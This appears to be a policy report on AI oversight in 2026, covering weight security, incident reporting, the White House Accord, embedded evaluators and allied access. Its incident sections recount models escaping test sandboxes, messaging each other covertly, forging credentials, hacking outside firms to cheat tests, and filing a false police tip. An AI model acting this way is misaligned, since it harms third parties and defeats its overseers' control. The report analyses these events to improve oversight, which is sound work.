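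Labs also get contradictory demands. In June the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 after Amazon's researchers got past its refusals. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's ban partly because Claude had refused requests from government users. Anthropic can partly meet both demands by making separate versions for the public and the government. But a lab that has watched this dispute might decide that leaving limits out of its government models is safer than defending them.

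Competitors may have influence too. Since 30 September, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, has helped lead Project Meridian, a Pentagon advisory panel under Michael. The panel began too late to have affected the designation. In November a judge called its work "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026).

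Michael had the clearest conflict of interest, since he assessed the risk of a company while negotiating its contract. The Pentagon's regulations for the older statute assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said his office had taken over the job for AI after a reorganisation, but nobody had changed the regulation. Lin counted this against the government. According to Anthropic's petition, the D.C. Circuit excused procedural failings in the other designation because a proper process wouldn't have changed Hegseth's decision. It probably wouldn't have, since he had already announced the decision on social media and called it final, but that is a good reason to have someone else assess the risk first.

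## Overseeing the companies and reporting incidents

A model can do harm without being released to the public, if someone steals its weights or if it damages other people's systems during testing. Testing the finished model doesn't address either danger, because both depend on how the developer runs its networks and experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during tests. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, so a review before release wouldn't have covered it.

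### Protecting the weights

Nobody can take back stolen weights, and a thief can sell copies of them. Theft would also defeat the purpose of a staged release, since attackers could have the model as early as the trusted partners.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, sets out the usual scale for weight security. Its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) are defined by the strongest attacker that a lab could probably stop.

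| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
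| SL5 | The same hackers on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Up to SL2, a lab mostly needs the precautions of any careful company, such as patching software quickly and managing passwords well. For SL3, it also has to reduce the number of people and programs that can read the weights. At SL5, RAND wanted the weights kept on a network cut off from the internet, which is hard to do while selling access to the model to hundreds of millions of people.

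A lab can slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting how much data can leave the servers that hold them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy it in about 27 minutes. If the servers can send out only 100 gigabytes a day, copying it takes 20 days, which gives the lab more time to notice. The thief could finish in five days by compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, but the model would then perform somewhat worse. The limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

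No leading lab appears to have published an independent assessment against RAND's levels, so officials have to infer the labs' security levels from other evidence. The security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025, roughly SL3, was meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated state attackers. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that by early April 2026 its exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. These are good steps, but a company still taking them in 2026 was probably well short of SL5.

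The evidence about OpenAI is more worrying. During the July incident, its own AI agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of the company's security monitoring tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also gained full control of a research cluster. A foreign hacker would first have to break into OpenAI's network, where the agents started. The cluster ran the virtual computers used for tests, so controlling it didn't necessarily give access to weights. Still, the agents had been misusing internal systems for weeks before OpenAI understood what was happening. A fair guess is that the leading labs are around SL2 or SL3, and there is no public evidence that any of them could keep out a determined state.

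Labs can buy most of what they need for SL3, but RAND thought reaching SL5 would take years and require help from national security agencies. A company can't read a foreign intelligence service's messages to find out which employee that service is trying to recruit, or check classified files on a job applicant's contacts. Intelligence agencies can also test a lab's defences with attack methods that commercial testers don't have.

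Some of this already happens for companies that do classified work. Anthropic, for example, took 18 months to get its facility clearance. But clearances normally cover people who handle government secrets, who aren't necessarily the people who can copy the weights. Extending vetting to everyone who can copy them would be awkward, because labs employ many foreign researchers. The labs would also be giving details of their defences and staff to a government that buys from them and has punished one of them.

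### Models that got out of their tests

The best-documented incident happened at OpenAI, which was testing whether several models could exploit software flaws. The models had reduced safeguards and were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they reached the internet through an internal service for installing software. They also used this service to leave messages for each other, although they were meant to work separately. Some then looked for answers to their test on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

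The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They were trying to cheat on the test, and many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. The incident also affected other organisations outside OpenAI. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that OpenAI later found more affected organisations than it had first reported.

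OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it understood what had happened. A security alert went off on 19 July, staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. Hugging Face had already announced a breach on 16 July.

But in late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using the internet and exchanging messages. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the internal service, and the security staff who repaired it restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. The leaders running that response didn't know about the messages. So an internal report from that team to OpenAI's leaders would have helped most.

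Anthropic reviewed its own records after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations while trying to solve hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside firm that ran the exercises, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data and continued even after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real machines. A newer research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging, but three unplanned incidents are a poor basis for comparing models.

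The earliest of these break-ins happened in April. Anthropic found them on 24 July, told Irregular and the victims on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. By then it still hadn't reached one of the three organisations, and the other two hadn't noticed anything before it contacted them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a much larger search later raised the count to four, all in exercises built by the same partner.

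Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August, which it also traced to a misconfiguration at Irregular. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, broke into a company and altered its systems. Irregular said this was the problem Anthropic had already disclosed and involved no sophisticated attack. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg two days after Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called the incident an autonomous attack on a real target and questioned whether Meta's containment was adequate. Both descriptions seem right, because the model didn't have to break out of anything to attack an outside company, and Meta had not made sure that such an attack was impossible.

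Incidents Anthropic reported in October were much milder, but some also went unnoticed for months. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The police filtered it out as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that Anthropic told the police in the week of 9 October. An Anthropic model had also filed 20 visa applications on a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. The department heard about them on 8 October and hadn't processed any.

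In July, Anthropic told the victims only three days after finding the break-ins. In autumn it took at least a week to tell the police, perhaps because the harm was small. In every case with known dates, though, most of the delay came before the lab knew anything was wrong.

Rare events are hard to find by sampling. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs, and only six of them involved a break-in. If a reviewer picks *n* of those runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six is about:

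1 − (1 − n/141,006)^6

For 1,000 runs that is about 4%, and for 10,000 runs about 36%. Anthropic says it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only afterward. An official who wants to know whether a lab would notice an incident should therefore ask what share of its runs the lab checks and how soon it checks them.

Anthropic now asks outside firms that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a set of rules. By default, the test environment has no connection except to the model, and testers verify this before every evaluation. They check that each task has a solution, since models that can't find one tend to look outside the test environment. They tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than that it has no access. A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model leaves the permitted area.

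Government testers need similar rules. On 4 August UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so sealing the environment wasn't an option, and only close monitoring could have stopped those actions.

### Whom a lab has to tell

No general federal law requires an American lab to report that its model has behaved dangerously. CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* describes the narrower rules that exist instead. Listed companies must tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Every state requires companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that hides known weaknesses from its customers. None of these rules covers a lab that finds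 alarming behaviour in a test before anyone is harmed. According to Axios, the unpublished White House framework has no process for public incident reports either.

California and New York have passed incident-reporting laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act largely follows California's definitions but gives developers less time to report. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines in days. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, but Meta has not.

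The OpenAI incident shows how differently these rules work. The table measures time from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Time allowed | Due date | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 4 August | Doubtful, since nobody was hurt |
| RAISE Act | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 23 July | No, its duties begin on 1 January 2027 |
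| EU AI Act and code of practice | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July | Probably, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| US securities rules | Investors | 4 business days after the company finds the incident material | 24 July at the earliest | Only to listed companies |
| General federal duty | Nobody | None | None | No such duty existed |

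SB 53 also gives developers 24 hours to tell the appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that puts lives in immediate danger. But the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Loss of control and theft of a model's weights count only if they cause death or injury, so a foreign government could copy a lab's best model without triggering a report to California.

California's best argument for including the OpenAI incident would rest on another part of the definition. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents got around controls, and some forged administrator credentials. OpenAI could reply that the agents were bypassing technical barriers rather than deceiving anyone, and that cheating on a test doesn't materially raise catastrophic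 risk. The law also excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exclusion probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because it designed the test to elicit hacking of the assigned targets, not of its own network.

The European rules fit the incident better, because the code of practice specifically lists serious cybersecurity breaches and the theft of weights. But the Act applies only to models that a company puts on the European market, and OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on general release on 9 July, also took part by reproducing one of the attacks and copying some private test data. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI could reasonably have argued that the European rules did not apply.

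OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July came before every date in the table, although an announcement isn't a formal report. Stricter deadlines would therefore have changed little. All these deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident or judges it serious, so a lab can avoid having to report what is in its test records by never reading them. Regulators could partly close this gap by requiring labs to check a minimum share of their runs within a set time. They could also ask for reports of near misses, such as the unauthorised internet access that an OpenAI team saw in late May, before any outside company had been broken into.

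SB 53 has one provision for models still inside a lab. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The public doesn't see these summaries. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised yearly report on critical safety incidents, which may be short because the law defines those incidents narrowly.

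The White House tried to fill the federal gap on 9 October, the day Anthropic published its account of the false tip. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, first reported that AI companies must now notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models. Officials called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but their statement didn't mention any penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. A lab would still be unwise to ignore it, because the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 showed what the administration can do to a company on short notice, whatever a court might eventually decide.

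### The Accord

Ten days before that announcement, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six companies promised four layers of control over their frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine links one promise, about hacking, to disclosures that three of the signatories made in the summer. On 3 December the companies and the White House agreed on dates, which are listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

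| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them out of systems they shouldn't enter | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
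| Board committee | Oversee the teams and the auditor, and see that the company fixes what they find | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Banks use much the same structure, and it suits what went wrong at OpenAI. Isolation failed as a control, and an internal team noticed, but its warning didn't reach the right people. An auditor could test whether warnings get through, for example by planting a harmless sign of trouble and measuring how long it takes to reach someone who can stop the experiment.

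The companies have to hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, so an auditor who starts on time may have nothing to audit against. Each company also sets its own standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides for no common auditor or single testing method. Even if six auditors reported that six companies met their own standards, an official still couldn't tell which company was safest.

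The Accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't require the companies to publish the audits or show them to the government. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, didn't sign, and neither did testing firms such as Irregular. The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, as plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

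According to the text, it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time, and bills in Congress would require audits. Until then, officials can start by checking whether each company has named an auditor by 31 December and said what the auditor is allowed to see.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

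The Force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's last deadline. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"* reports, citing a copy of the charter obtained by Politico, that Wiles can extend the Force's term or hand its work to another agency.

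Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* cites reports that the Force will consider whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. This is the most important part of the charter for incident reporting. Yet on 9 October, five days after its creation, the Force announced that notification was already an obligation. The charter suggests the administration knows that the announcement didn't make notification a legal requirement.

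Clayton has cited how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve handle risk as a model for AI. Both agencies have their own inspectors and legal powers, which the Force lacks. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a similar complaint, saying the plan lacked authorisation from Congress. Michael's role may also worry Anthropic, since he wrote the memo that led to the company's designation as a supply chain risk. Labs will presumably consider who will read their reports when deciding how much to tell the Force about a failure.

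### Evaluators inside the labs

The labs have meanwhile begun to let outsiders work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests models, had much the same access as its own employees. In November, OpenAI described its arrangements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The other three are Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally.

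| | METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's other evaluators | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to an employee's | Less | Whatever falls within a scope agreed with each |
| Right to publish | Yes, and Anthropic can't veto a report | More limited | Yes, independently |
| What the lab can do | Require narrow redactions | Depends on the agreement | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |
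| What an official can verify | Whether the company's account of its practices is true | Results of particular tests | Claims within the agreed scope |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is better than OpenAI's for checking how a company behaves. Suppose Anthropic states that it reviews every test run within a day. Someone with an employee's access can look at the review system, talk to the people who run it, and find the runs that nobody checked. An assessor at OpenAI could do the same only if its scope included test monitoring. If OpenAI's assessors don't mention a problem, an official needs to know whether they looked for it.

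OpenAI's four assessors use different methods, so a mistake by one is less likely to go unnoticed. METR works at both companies and could notice when one does something better than the other, but officials would be taking a risk by relying on a single small organisation for their view of the whole industry.

A lab's power to redact a report matters less if readers can see where the lab used it and roughly why. A lab has to be able to remove the details of an unfixed flaw. Delays could do more harm, because a report that arrives a month after a model's release can't influence the decision to release it. An official could deal with both problems by asking for a private copy of the full report when the evaluator finishes it. Neither company's announcement gives officials reason to assume they will receive one.

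Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but a bank examiner works for the government, has a legal right to see the books, and belongs to an agency that can order the bank to change. METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company invited them. This arrangement is still a large improvement on reading a company's own blog post, and METR has done this kind of work under pressure. It investigated the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident with the research group Redwood, and the two published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's.

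None of these evaluators is mainly a computer security firm. They can assess whether a model tries to escape much better than whether a foreign intelligence service could steal it. To check weight security, an official would need an examiner with a clearance, knowledge of how states break in, and permission to attack the lab's network. The Accord's auditors could do some of this work if the companies choose them for it, but the Accord's published commitments don't mention protecting the weights from theft.

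## Working with other governments

Hospitals, banks and ministries outside the United States increasingly use AI models made by a few American companies. Their governments can't guarantee continued access to those models, and most can't inspect them any more closely than a paying customer can. The June export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made allies take this dependence seriously. In September they learned that even Britain, which has the most experienced government testers, could lose early access to new models at the White House's request.

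### How allies took the June shutdown

The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, had his officials ask Washington to exempt Britain over the weekend after the order. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of that. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that American officials expected any relaxation to apply to the whole world rather than to favoured countries. That happened with Fable 5, but Mythos 5 came back only for approved American organisations, as Newsday reported.

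Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. The term fits how quickly the models became unavailable, but it exaggerates the harm done in June. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few hospitals could have come to depend on it, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. An order against a model that a health service had used for a year would do much more harm.

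A government that wants to prepare for Washington restricting access to an American model has no very good options. Hosting the model in a European data centre wouldn't help, because an American company has to obey an American order wherever its servers are. Adding a second American supplier helps only if Washington restricts one company at a time. In late June the restrictions overlapped, with OpenAI limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request while Fable 5 was still offline.

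Nobody can switch off a model once a ministry has downloaded its weights. But the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the frontier, and many ministries won't want to use them. How much the gap matters depends on the job. A hospital could probably summarise patient records with last year's model, provided it has tested that replacement in advance. A bank searching its software for flaws is worse off, because attackers may have a newer model.

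Before June, Britain's Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, had already warned in a speech that countries that fail to master AI risk losing control over their security, according to the government announcement *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain should develop more of its own technology, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. He also announced a task force to protect government systems. By then, two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in those systems. This work is useful, but it probably makes Britain more dependent on American models in the short run.

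Allies have also worked more with each other. In May, before the export order, UK AISI agreed to deepen its partnership with Australia's AI safety institute. Britain and Germany published a joint statement on advanced AI on 30 June, the day the order ended. Given the timing, neither was necessarily a response to the order.

American models can harm a country that never bought them. On 23 September Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June and gained access to files, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Australia needed OpenAI to control its agents and report the breach quickly, and buying from another company wouldn't have protected the country.

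### Waiting for Mythos

Foreign banks and agencies also complained that they got the best defensive tool late. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations when it launched the model in early September. By November some foreign companies had it too, and Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 to firms in the United States and abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

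A European bank that wanted Mythos 5 at its launch on 9 June and got Mythos 5.2 on 9 November would have waited five months. Leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by about four to seven months, so the bank could have lost most or all of the head start that a staged release is supposed to give defenders. The loss would mostly affect software the bank wrote for itself.

Foreign organisations can now apply for Mythos themselves, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs them to its verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. It isn't clear how much say American officials have over the result. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* gives two accounts. CNBC reported in July that the labs' partner lists would need explicit government approval, while a White House official said that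 the government doesn't approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. If CNBC is right, American officials may decide whether a French bank can use the model, even though they have no obligation to the bank.

Leaders at the G7 summit discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give access to certain countries. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) predicts that this will increase fears of a security gap between countries inside and outside the scheme. The United States has a selfish reason to keep that gap small, since American banks and manufacturers are connected to foreign ones and attackers can get in through the weaker partner. But American officials can't easily check the security of a foreign company.

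### The dispute over UK AISI's access

In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. According to a Financial Times report cited by eWeek, this caused concern in the institute and elsewhere in the British government. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

A likely explanation appeared on 24 September, when Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026) summarises their report in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The request came from ONCD, the White House cyber office. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before the models went to partners, and that it had also made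 the request "because they're American companies".

The official also described this as the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's testing of unreleased American models, which began well before 2026 and was sometimes done alongside CAISI. The administration may have meant a policy it had recently adopted.

Anthropic declined to comment on the request to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. In its launch announcement for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had said only that it was working with the US government to expand access to more partners at home and abroad. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The British government played down its importance, saying in a statement carried by Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* that the institute still worked closely with Washington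 and both companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the missing access in a letter to members of Parliament.

On 11 October, less than three weeks after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it after Narayan lobbied for a change. Trump's representatives and the two companies had no immediate comment, according to a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed the change in his speech the next day and partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had talked to technology executives.

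UK AISI has since returned to early testing, at least of Anthropic's models. It tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before their release in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It is less clear whether the institute also tested OpenAI's models before release. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports tests with the models' hacking safeguards switched off, which requires OpenAI's cooperation. However, its summary doesn't state when the institute received GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

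Neither government has published the terms of the October change, so British officials have no public document to cite if they don't receive the next model. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* also quotes him as saying he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest generation.

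### Should the Americans go first?

The best argument for the September request is secrecy. Testers hold unprotected models and guides to the models' safeguards, so each additional tester gives a foreign intelligence service another target. If American testers find that a model can break into a system the Pentagon uses, officials will also want to repair that system before telling anyone else, including allies.

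A less comfortable reason for the request is that it lets the United States use a model first, though no official has given this reason. The NSA reportedly uses Mythos to attack foreign networks, and it benefits more from a period when only Americans have a model than from one shared with another country. Without this reason, the stated one isn't fully convincing, because UK AISI doesn't attack American systems. Giving the institute a model endangers those systems only if it leaks the model or Britain uses the model against the United States.

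Secrecy is also a weak reason to exclude Britain, since the two countries' intelligence agencies have shared some of their most sensitive material for decades. If officials worry about the institute's security, they could inspect it, or ask labs to let the testers work on the labs' servers so that no weights leave the country.

UK AISI is probably better at this work than CAISI, its American counterpart. It has about eight times the budget, and CAISI has been losing staff and directors. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star, describes a staff that includes former OpenAI and Google employees. In May, the institute's staff were using a custom algorithm to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will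 need more access as models become more sophisticated if they are to help developers find jailbreaks.

A second tester is valuable even if it is no better than the first. Suppose each institute has a 60% chance of finding a particular serious weakness. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is:

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%

The gain is smaller if they share methods and so miss the same weaknesses, and zero if they would always find the same ones. UK AISI builds many of its own tests, so some gain is likely. Its latest test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours the first time the institute used it. American officials would presumably want to know about such a result before a release.

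Testing in sequence may also take longer than a launch schedule allows. If American officials use the full 30 days allowed by the June order and the lab then releases the model to everyone, UK AISI gets no time to test it before release. If the lab first gives the model to trusted partners for another 30 days, the institute could test it then, while the lab can still change the public version's safeguards. So the order of testing matters less when releases have a partner stage. A sensible compromise would let both institutes start on the same day, but allow American officials to hold back particular findings about flaws in American systems until somebody has fixed the flaws.

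Other countries have less to bargain with. Australia and Germany can learn from UK AISI's results if Britain is free to share them, but a lab or the White House might make secrecy a condition of access. Conner noted that the unpublished American framework may also restrict sharing.

### The European Union's binding duties

The EU relies more on law than on voluntary cooperation. Its AI Act imposes duties on any company that puts a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" on the European market, wherever the company is based. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. A training run of 1.8×10^26 operations crosses the threshold about 5.6% of the way through, or on the sixth day if it runs at a steady rate for 100 days. Labs plan such runs in advance, so the two weeks may begin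 before training does.

The developer then has to test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the machines it runs on. These duties began in August 2025. The voluntary code of practice, published a month earlier, describes in more detail how to meet them. Companies that sign it promise to write down how they will manage serious risks, to report to the Commission's AI Office on each model around the time of its release, and in most cases to use independent outside evaluators. A company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, has the same legal duties but must show in its own way that it meets them.

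For the first year the Commission couldn't enforce any of this against the makers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and to evaluate models, either directly or through experts it appoints. The company may have to give access to the model through an API or by other means, and this can include the source code. The Commission can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

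These powers are four months old, too new to judge by completed cases. The Commission has to gather documents, perhaps run its own evaluation, and hear the company's side before it imposes a fine. Officials will probably settle many problems privately before then, and outsiders may not learn that a lab changed a model at the Commission's request.

European officials have a legal right to examine a model on sale in Europe, and the White House can't take that right away simply by asking a lab not to cooperate. But they may not see the model before customers do. The EU AI Act doesn't require a lab to wait for the Commission's approval before launch, and under the code of practice, the lab submits its own report at about the time it releases the model. UK AISI, which has no legal powers, has had access to some models weeks before release.

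The Act also doesn't help a hospital that loses access to its model, because the Commission can't make the United States keep a model available. Using the Commission's strongest powers, such as taking an American model off the European market, would make the shortage worse. A lab that finds the duties too burdensome can also launch later in Europe or not at all. These risks limit how much pressure the Commission can apply while Europe lacks models of the same quality.

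### China's registration system

China is the only one of the four that requires companies to clear a government process before offering many AI services to the public. The main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials interpret that condition broadly enough to cover ordinary chatbots.

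A technical document from 2024, TC260-003, describes such an assessment. The provider, or a firm it hires, prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It asks the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The provider tests harmless questions too, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those, so that it can't pass by refusing everything. A national standard with a similar approach followed in November 2025.

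A model could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass the main test. That may be tolerable if the answers are rude or inaccurate, but it would be far too lenient if they explained how to make a pathogen. Most of the 31 risks concern content, such as political material, discrimination and violations of people's rights. The assessment wasn't designed to measure whether a model can take over a company's network, so a foreign buyer learns little about that from a Chinese registration and can learn more from CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2.

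The rules also focus on services, whereas many Chinese labs publish their models' weights. The Cyberspace Administration can stop a company from running a chatbot in China, but it can't recall a copy of a model that someone in Brazil has downloaded. The 2023 rules don't apply to a company that develops a model and uses it only internally.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. These standards could cover training and internal use, when some of the worst American incidents of 2026 happened. The announcement is only a plan, and its value will depend on whether the standards include tests for hacking, weapons and loss of control.

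| | What triggers review | Legal force | Who tests | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A classified hacking threshold, or a lab's agreement with CAISI | Voluntary | CAISI, the NSA and other agencies | None under the June order, though Commerce has used export law to restrict two models already on sale |
| Britain | A lab agrees to give UK AISI a model | Voluntary | UK AISI | None |
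| European Union | A general-purpose model with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Binding | The developer and outside evaluators; the AI Office can run its own evaluation | No approval before launch, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| China | A public service that can shape opinion or mobilise people | Binding | The provider or a firm it hires, with a check by the regulator | Yes, by refusing registration |

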